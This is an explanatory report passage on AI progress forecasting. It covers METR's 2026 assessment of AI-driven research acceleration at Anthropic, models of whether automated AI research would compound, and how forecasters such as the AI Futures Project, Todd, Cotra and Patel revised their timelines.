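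It also can't show that the gap is growing, because that requires measurements at two dates. Greenblatt's estimates suggest that the gap within software is wider than expected, not that it is growing. The Remote Labor Index is evidence against a growing gap, since performance on human-graded work improved faster than the software trend would predict. On present evidence, the gap is large for research but may be narrowing for professional work with a clear brief.

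A widening gap wouldn't necessarily justify later dates either. Suppose the time horizon doubles every two months on verifiable tasks and every eight months on open-ended ones. After two years, the ratio between the two horizons will have grown 512-fold, but the open-ended horizon will still have grown eightfold. The date of a milestone that requires open-ended work depends on the eight-month doubling time, however fast the other horizon grows.

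The argument about organizations is stronger, but it mostly concerns when AI will have its effects rather than when capable AI will be built. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. Kapoor and colleagues now use the example of medicine, where AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. This is a good reason to expect cures, and many economic effects, to come well after the AI that makes them possible.

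Slow adoption has much less effect on the date of TED-AI, because the definition depends on what AI could do and allows time to prepare. It also matters less inside an AI company, which can adopt its own tools without persuading a hospital or a regulator. Businesses have bought AI quickly, as the twelvefold rise in Anthropic's large customers shows, but buying a subscription is easier than introducing a new way of working.

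### Results outside code that would change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that coding ability will soon spread to open-ended work. If it does, the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2030 is 60%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 15%. The overall forecast is then 33%. The forecaster thinks the rise in the Remote Labor Index was 2.5 times as likely if ability is spreading as if it isn't, which raises the forecast to 43%. The rejection of the two papers was perhaps two-thirds as likely if ability is spreading, which lowers the forecast to 39%.

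The table starts from 39% and shows the effect of each possible result by itself. The likelihood ratios are rough guesses.

| Result by the end of 2027 | Likelihood ratio | Chance of TED-AI by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors accept half of 20 new AI papers, without knowing which papers AI wrote | 10 | 56% |
| AI completes over 80% of freelance projects, including ones with client meetings and teamwork | 4 | 52% |
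| Leading models score over 50% on a new kind of test on the day it comes out | 3 | 50% |
| Gains on freelance projects turn out to be mostly in programming | 1/3 | 27% |
| The Remote Labor Index stays below 50% while the software horizon grows tenfold | 1/6 | 22% |

The accepted papers would matter most because they test the kind of work agents have done worst at. They would make the coding trend a reason to expect TED-AI before 2031, which this forecaster had thought less likely than not. A low score on the freelance index would be strong evidence against it, because 41.3% leaves plenty of room to improve. If progress on the index stopped while coding kept accelerating, gains in coding would clearly not be carrying over to freelance work.

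A high score on a new test's first day is better evidence of general ability than a fast rise afterwards. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 60% in less than six months, which could be because general ability was growing or because companies had trained on similar games. Companies can't train so directly for a kind of test that nobody has seen. If scores on each new test keep starting near zero and then become high within a year, AI is probably entering new fields because companies work on them one at a time. The timeline would then depend on how many fields remain and how hard it is to grade work in them, and faster coding would shorten it only modestly.

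## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, every milestone that depends on better models should arrive sooner. Until autumn 2026, outsiders had to infer the size of this effect from surveys and counts of code. METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and its findings persuaded several forecasters that automated research was much closer than they had thought.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

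METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team didn't try Anthropic's unreleased models, but it learned when each became available to most employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, calls this availability date one of the most useful in the assessment, because it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

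Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate covers only progress on well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

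Suppose an index rises 10 points one year and 19 the next. If the scale is stretched near the top, so that 19 points there represent as much improvement as 11 lower down, progress sped up only 1.1x instead of 1.9x. The scores alone don't show whether the scale is stretched.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would favour the smaller estimate, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', which would not. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If its pace then was a quarter below normal, a measured acceleration of 1.9x would put its new pace at only about 1.4x normal.

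The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. They fit a steeper line better than a one-time jump, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at its old rate.

METR guessed AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas. AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training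 by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

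Readers still know more than they would from a company statement. METR controlled its own conclusions, took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and could say where a redaction mattered. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed that person's work. But METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the matter.

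A forecaster can treat METR's judgement as a noisy measurement. Suppose the forecaster thinks it 30% likely that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress at least 1.5x. METR might have a 60% chance of reporting a doubling mostly due to AI if this is true, and perhaps a 15% chance if it is false. After such a report, the forecaster should raise the 30% to about 63%. Someone who trusted METR less would use a smaller likelihood ratio, but would need a reason to think its staff had misread data nobody else can see.

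In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Readers could miss how close to 2 its estimate was. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. These measurements are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

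The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. This baseline is somewhat stricter than METR's, which is an average that includes a slow stretch. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

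### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. She argues that AI can double the pace of overall progress only if it speeds up the researchers by much more than a factor of two.

Effective compute grows 24-fold a year if training compute grows fourfold and algorithms improve sixfold. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means growing 24², or 576-fold, a year. If training compute still grows only fourfold, algorithms must improve 144-fold, which on the same scale is ln 144 / ln 6 ≈ 2.8 times as fast as before. Cotra puts this figure at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the true acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

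The next step is from algorithms to people. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so Cotra uses a simple formula from economics:

pace of algorithmic progress = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

If labour and compute matter equally, a is 0.5, and with no extra compute, doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. The extra labour here comes from researchers working faster, which Redwood Research calls serial labour acceleration, rather than from adding researchers.

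Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose a company's staff normally grows 1.6-fold a year and its experiment compute fourfold. If the two count equally, research effort grows √(1.6 × 4) ≈ 2.5-fold a year. If that growth is only enough to keep the pace steady, each year's worth of progress makes further progress 2.5 times as hard. To go 2.5 times as fast, the company needs 6.25 times the labour at first, and about 10 times once it is three months ahead of the old schedule.

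Cotra's rough estimate is also 10, with wide uncertainty. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the figure from Anthropic's staff, who said in October that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast. That figure came from informal emoji polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The calculation is also fragile, because a company a full year ahead of the old schedule would need 40 times the labour, which nobody has reported.

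Earlier evidence suggested a much smaller effect. The most likely uplift for mid-2026 seemed to be 1.5x to 2.5x. Under the same formula, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find, that would make overall progress only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. Either uplift rose several-fold by October, the earlier estimates were far too low, or something besides AI explains much of METR's result.

### If compute matters more than labour

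The answer depends heavily on the weight given to labour. The table shows how much labour would be needed to speed up algorithmic progress by each factor if experiment compute stayed on its old trend, without accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Weight of labour (a) | 2x faster | 2.5x faster | 3x faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.7x | 3.7x | 4.8x |
| 55% | 3.5x | 5.3x | 7.4x |
| 50% | 4x | 6.3x | 9x |
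| 30% | 10x | 21x | 39x |

The bottom row can be read in two ways. Someone who accepts METR's account and thinks compute matters most has to believe that Anthropic's researchers have become at least ten times as productive. A more natural conclusion is that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thought.

Even the bottom row assumes that enough labour can always make up for missing compute. With a different formula,

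pace = (½ × labour^(−½) + ½ × compute^(−½))^(−2)

no amount of labour could raise the pace more than fourfold. Reaching 2.5x would take about 14 times the labour. Overall progress, including the usual growth in training compute, could never be more than about 2.7 times as fast as before. A company at 2x would be closer to its ceiling than to its starting point, and its benchmark scores would give no warning.

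Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the assessment counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. Davidson finds it more plausible that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace, but the assessment does not test this more moderate view. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR wasn't confident in this finding, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks.

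### Choosing better experiments

AI could ease a shortage of compute by choosing experiments that teach researchers more. Making all of a company's experiments twice as informative would be equivalent to doubling its experiment compute, and, with equal weights, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast. This gain would be in addition to any time saved on programming.

Agents were still poor at finding and choosing ideas when Ryan Greenblatt tried them in March 2026. Brinsa reads METR's account as showing that in October, AI at Anthropic was still mainly helping people do research.

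A good test of this ability would separate research taste from coding skill. The model could design the experiments and draw the conclusions while a fixed coding agent did the programming, and human experts could attempt the same tasks with the same compute. Even if the model beat the experts, the test would not show whether it could decide which problems are worth working on, as researchers at a company also have to do.

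### The AI Futures Project's seven dates

Lifland and colleagues responded within a week, estimating that METR's figures imply a 1.7x speed-up due to AI alone, or roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, had given a probability of under 4% for a speed-up that large by November. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

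They then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive, using several methods.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing amount of uplift that each ECI point brings, using staff reports | December 2027 |
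| The same, assuming no real automation until a year ago | July 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if AI can keep improving its software on fixed hardware | During 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model runs thousands of simulations with different settings, and it gives the earliest date because they discarded every run that didn't reach the speed-up METR reported. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4 in 100 runs had reached 1.7x. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, and automation then accelerated progress further. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the dates moved later.

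Filtering works well if the model's structure is right and only its settings are uncertain. If the model leaves out something important, the surviving runs may match the data for the wrong reasons and still give a precise date. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in both the settings and the structure, but their analysis was preliminary and they could not settle on an explanation.

The dates also agree more closely than the evidence justifies, because most of the methods use the METR estimate, Anthropic's records or reports from its staff. If Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, or its staff exaggerate, several dates will be wrong in the same direction. The mid-2028 date relies on self-reported figures that may be too high, though the group also thinks the true curve may rise faster than an exponential. A range from early 2027 to mid-2028 therefore fairly reflects the Anthropic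 data but is too narrow as a forecast.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. Using Greenblatt's model, which gives labour a weight of 55%, Tadepalli calculates that experiment compute at twice its usual level would speed up overall progress 1.24x with no extra help from AI.

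A company whose researchers have become more productive has a good reason to give them more compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that if Anthropic increased compute in proportion to the productivity uplift, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. If labour and compute both rise 2.5-fold, the pace rises by a factor of 2.5^0.55 × 2.5^0.45 = 2.5. With compute fixed, labour would have had to rise 5.3-fold to produce the same speedup. An uplift of 2.5 is also consistent with the earlier evidence, so this explanation doesn't require researchers to have become ten times as fast within months.

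Growth in the computing power available for experiments seems to be the strongest alternative to METR's account. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, while Anthropic's spending on compute grew about fourfold a year. That left plenty of new chips for experiments, though they were also in demand for serving customers. An acceleration driven by more compute would still depend partly on AI, but it would be less likely to run away because each further step would need more chips and electricity.

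Tadepalli also tests the reported uplift by asking what people would give up to keep it. If AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute, or 98% of its researchers, to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same arithmetic, those answers imply an uplift of only about 1.3x, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

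This is a better question than "how many times faster are you?", because it makes people think about a trade-off. But the two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's staff were comparing new models with one from around the end of 2025, which must already have helped them. If GPT-5.2 made them 1.2 times as fast, their total uplift would be about 1.6x, still far below 7x or 12x.

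Google DeepMind's recovery in 2026 is another reason for doubt. Its public models were well behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI in spring but were competitive again by November. If better internal AI were the main source of progress, the leaders should have pulled further ahead. Google may have caught up by using its very large supply of chips, which would support the view that compute matters most. Alternatively, the leaders may have stronger models that they have not released.

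Benchmark tuning could also produce some of the measured acceleration. If Anthropic trained harder on tasks that resemble the tests, scores could rise faster even if general ability did not. METR notes that the company's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and that the link between its measure and wider ability is uncertain. Index scores are also hard to convert into anything more concrete. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used an index score to estimate that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 87 hours, about twice Todd's estimate of 40.

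Some people accept METR's result and still expect the broadest milestones to come late. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR studied only AI research, so its report is no evidence that a SAR could quickly master other fields. If those fields need data that can only be collected slowly from the outside world, a SAR would shorten the wait for TED-AI by less than Lifland and colleagues' model implies.

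### Whether the loop would feed itself

A speed-up from AI doesn't have to keep growing. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort improves the models. Weakness in any one step can stop the acceleration from compounding.

The research organization Forethought argues that the loop is probably strong enough, because AI software has improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. At the growth rates used above, efficiency improves sixfold a year, or 2.6 doublings, while staff grows 1.6-fold, or 0.68 doublings. Each doubling of staff has therefore come with 3.8 doublings of efficiency. Once AIs do the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. On these figures, each round of the loop would be much faster than the last.

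But experiment compute was growing too, and Forethought lists a fixed supply of compute among the main obstacles. If compute deserves as much credit as labour, total effort grew by 1.34 doublings a year, and each doubling of effort produced 1.9 doublings of efficiency. Doubling labour while compute stays fixed raises effort by only half a doubling, so it yields about 0.97 doublings of efficiency. The loop speeds up if this figure is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The figure would be 1.7 with a weight of 70% on labour and 0.5 with a weight of 30%, so whether the loop speeds up or slows down can depend on a weight that nobody has measured well.

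Anthropic's past year is a rough check on the loop's other link, from better software to more labour. If overall progress doubled while training compute grew as usual, algorithms improved about 144-fold, or 7.2 doublings. The tenfold increase in labour that Cotra suggests is only 3.3 doublings. On these figures, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency brought less than half a doubling of labour, and part of the labour gain came from larger training runs. At that rate, the loop would weaken if compute stayed fixed.

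The link could become stronger later. If AI does 90% of the work in almost no time, people are ten times as fast, and at 99% they are a hundred times as fast. Most of the gain in labour therefore comes in the last stage of automation, and a feedback loop that looks weak when AI does half the work may still accelerate sharply. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* adds that any such acceleration is one part of an S-shaped curve, in which growth later slows and eventually stops.

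Davidson updated strongly towards earlier automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress then keeps accelerating to superintelligence. Davidson says such an explosion still might or might not happen. Someone who doubts that AI caused the recent acceleration should conclude instead that progress was easier to make than it had seemed, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew unusually fast.

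### Readings that would separate a loop from a one-time gain

Another six months of scores from Anthropic's internal models would test whether 2026 was only a one-time jump. The table shows progress after November 2026, measured in months of progress at the old pace. In the last row, the pace starts at twice the old one and doubles every year, which is roughly how fast AI's contribution grew if it rose from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November.

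| What happened in 2026 | Progress after 6 months | Progress after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| A one-time jump, after which the old pace returns | 6 months | 12 months |
| A lasting move to twice the old pace | 12 months | 24 months |
| A loop that keeps speeding up | 14 months | 35 months |

By May 2027 the one-time jump should be easy to tell apart from the lasting change and the loop, but those two would still look almost the same. Even after a year, the average pace would be 2.0 in one case and 2.9 in the other. That gap is narrower than METR's present interval, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and is also based on about a year of faster progress. A forecaster who waits for benchmark scores to prove that progress is compounding will probably find out very late.

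Figures on experiment compute would help sooner. If Anthropic disclosed that its experiment compute had stayed on trend since October 2025, Tadepalli's main alternative would be wrong and METR's 80% figure would be more believable. If that compute had grown twice as fast as usual, a forecaster should expect future progress to depend heavily on the supply of chips. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway.

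Anthropic could also ask its staff OpenAI's question about giving up compute. With Greenblatt's weights, researchers should accept losing about 94% of their experiment compute to keep their models if the true uplift is 10x, and about 67% if it is 2.5x. If they answered around 30%, it would be very hard to believe that AI caused most of the acceleration.

The same assessment at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would show whether Anthropic is a special case. It would be especially useful to compare two companies with similar AI tools but different growth in compute. If experiments are the bottleneck, the company with less new compute should fall behind. New tests on which models don't yet score near the maximum would show whether tuning had inflated the scores.

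Public contests avoid the problem of redaction. The NanoGPT speedrun, for example, is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and METR's *Notes* list a study that separates human contributions to it from those of AI agents. If agents began setting most of the new records, and the records kept coming faster on the same hardware, anyone could see that AI was improving algorithms without extra compute. However, the models are tiny, and improvements that help at that size may do little for leading models.

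## How forecasters revised their dates, and how accurate they were

The AI Futures Project postponed its forecast dates by years, then less than a year later began to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. Some of the group's revisions after April 2025 were responses to news about AI. Others came from corrections to its own model, which would have changed the dates even without new AI releases.

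### Six sets of dates in nineteen months

The table follows the group's two longest-standing forecasters. AGI here means Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), and AC is the Automated Coder.

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | (starting point) |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | Model corrections; weak evidence of AI speeding up work |
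| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | A new model |
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods, with similar results |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The new model of December 2025 is the clearest case of a revision that owed little to new AI test results. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than AC, in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed about two years of the difference to a smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automatic. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added a year, and counting the compute that experiments need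 added another. Changes to other inputs added the last year. Only 0.6 years of that came directly from new test results, which showed AI's time horizons growing more slowly than the group had predicted.

The two-year item came mostly from correcting mistakes. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though ideas get harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before the milestone. Lifland never fully trusted the model and gave a personal median of 2030 when the model's output was December 2028, so the published forecasts moved less than the model's output did.

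Kokotajlo mostly followed the new model despite a strong intuition that AC was at most five years away. His intuition was that roughly the events of *AI 2027* would happen, a year or two late, and it has been more accurate than the model. He also thought the fast growth in time horizons would more likely than not slow within a year or two, as companies ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning.

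Kokotajlo wrote down what would justify changing his dates again. AI revenue growth of at least fourfold in 2026 would favour earlier dates, and growth of twofold or less would favour later ones. By July, according to Wiblin, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing about eightfold a year.

Coding results had already moved the dates by then. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimates of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought AC would need from three years to one. Going from a one-hour horizon to three working years (6,000 hours) takes 12.6 doublings, so by a rough calculation Kokotajlo's faster doubling brings the date forward by about 19 months. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six more months.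 Both effects were smaller in practice because the group's model shortens each successive doubling, but perhaps a quarter of the move came from a judgement about what AC requires. Some of the faster doubling also came from METR's change of tasks.

The August revision changed the methods more than the dates. The group added forecasts based on uplift and revenue to the one based on time horizons, and all three gave similar dates for AC. This agreement gave Lifland and colleagues some confidence, but they admitted they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's result before settling on its inputs.

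METR's assessment then caused the largest move towards earlier dates. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's model had not predicted the speed-up that METR reported, so this revision was almost entirely a response to evidence. In August, the speed-up from AI had been one of the measures furthest behind the *AI 2027* scenario, but Lifland and colleagues calculated that it was now five months ahead.

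The Epoch Capabilities Index kept climbing at its faster, post-2024 rate in the second half of 2025, so anyone who used the group's dates to gauge AI progress would have wrongly concluded that progress had slowed.

### The dispute over the original model

The old model's flaws had been public since June 2025, when the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, went through its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The main target was a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together, however many there are, fit into a fixed period:

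4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On the model's superexponential curve, the length of task AI can complete becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The model starts at 15 minutes and reaches ten working years after about 37 months. It would take only eight months longer if the starting value were 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times smaller. When someone tried the 15-nanosecond start in the full simulation, which also included ordinary exponential growth, the median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

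titotal also objected that the model treated the 10% and the starting horizon as exactly known, and that the arguments for the curve were thin. In particular, titotal doubted that a year-long task needs few skills beyond those for a week-long one.

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the corrections and paid titotal $500 for them. They withdrew one argument for the curve, based on companies releasing models sooner after training, because titotal had shown that this was, if anything, evidence against it. But they still considered superhuman coders by the end of 2027 a serious possibility, and said that even someone who rejected the curve should put the probability above 10%. They found faster-than-exponential growth most plausible for very long tasks, since going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year ones ought to be easier than going from one day to ten. They also said that nobody had the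 data to check every important part of such a model, and invited critics to build a better one. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely each calculation should match past data, and argues that titotal sometimes demanded too much.

titotal was right about the curve, which was already far ahead of real time horizons by the end of 2025. Yet the scenario has done well. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put real progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from about 65% in April. They graded their own work, and the result depends on which measures they include and how they combine them. They also recorded misses. The scenario had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which didn't happen, and had the leading American company much better protected against theft than any real one was.

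Lifland conceded that he had probably fitted the model's inputs to his existing beliefs to some extent. The scenario's good record is therefore better evidence that its authors have good judgement than that their model is reliable.

### Forecasts that events overtook

Most other forecasters were further off, and they nearly always underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions, including some Todd had made for a forecasting panel in August 2025.

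| What was forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
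| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever the company heads expected within six months took six to 18 months.

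The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences were surveyed about when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. An OpenAI model solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow in September 2026. Todd had expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight, and partly for that reason gave such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

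Ajeya Cotra made the fastest reversal. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Within weeks, METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, half the forecast with ten months remaining. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and raised the estimate to over 100 hours.

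Cotra also began to doubt that the measure would remain meaningful. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, but a team can divide a month-long project, and a project of several years is mostly a collection of shorter ones. If AI managers could assign the pieces, agents that reliably finished 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

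### Averaged trends and S-curves

Todd traces many of the low forecasts to early 2025, when nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. A natural response was to predict growth halfway between the old trend and the new one. Time horizons grow 11-fold in two years if they double every seven months, and 64-fold if they double every four months. Averaging the two growth rates gives 26-fold, which is wrong by a factor of about 2.4 whichever trend continues.

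Averaging two trends is reasonable when they are equally likely, because it limits the worst error. But it hides that the forecaster expects one of two quite different outcomes, and it becomes a mistake once new results favour one of them. In Cotra's January forecast, for example, the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, which Cotra raised to 24 because growth might have sped up. If Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours had kept doubling every four months, it would have reached 48 hours by then. Cotra's 80th percentile was 40 hours, so the forecast gave the recent trend less than a 20% chance of continuing.

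Test scores cause a different error, because they tend to follow an S-curve. Suppose a model's log odds of answering correctly rise by 2 each year, so that its score goes from 0.7% to 5%, 28%, 74% and 96%. Someone who draws a straight line through the first two scores will predict 9% for the third instead of 28%. Todd similarly argues that a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, and much more than one from 10% to 12%. Near the top of the curve, a straight line predicts scores that are too high. Extending the line from 28% to 74% gives an impossible 120% the following year.

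The S-curve explains only part of the miss on FrontierMath, because Todd also underestimated the rate of progress. Todd's predictions of 32% for 2026 and 97% for 2030 imply that the log odds would rise by about 1.1 a year. Between the end of 2025 and September 2026, the score went from 40% to 94%, so the log odds rose by about 4.2 a year, almost four times as fast. Todd reports correcting both errors by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately since.

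### Why Patel now expects 2030 and Erdil 2040

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had long argued that AI's inability to learn on the job would hold it back, and early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now estimates that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

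AI's progress in mathematics did most to change Patel's mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium problem in 88 hours. Sceptics such as the philosopher Toby Ord reply that AI has proved other people's conjectures but shown little sign of asking deep questions of its own. Patel accepts this but argues that it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians mostly want understanding, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth relatively little to them. AI companies want whatever makes a model better, even if no one understands why, so an AI that worked tirelessly through well-defined problems would be very valuable to them.

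The argument holds only if a computer can check the results of AI research. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers Cindy Wu, a critic who says that choosing what to measure is most of the work. Patel points to existing measures, such as the loss on unseen text, and proposes others, such as how quickly a model masters a new video game. Patel concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that a model able to solve a Millennium problem can't do a video editor's job.

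This seems a good reason to expect rapid gains in the parts of AI research that resemble optimization. It is weaker support for the date of 2030, because testing an idea for training a large model may take a lot of compute, whereas a computer can check a proof with little.

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen the same results and gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI research would speed itself up dramatically on a fixed supply of chips (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not over the next three years, while Erdil considers the evidence insufficient and gives it a 10% to 20% chance.

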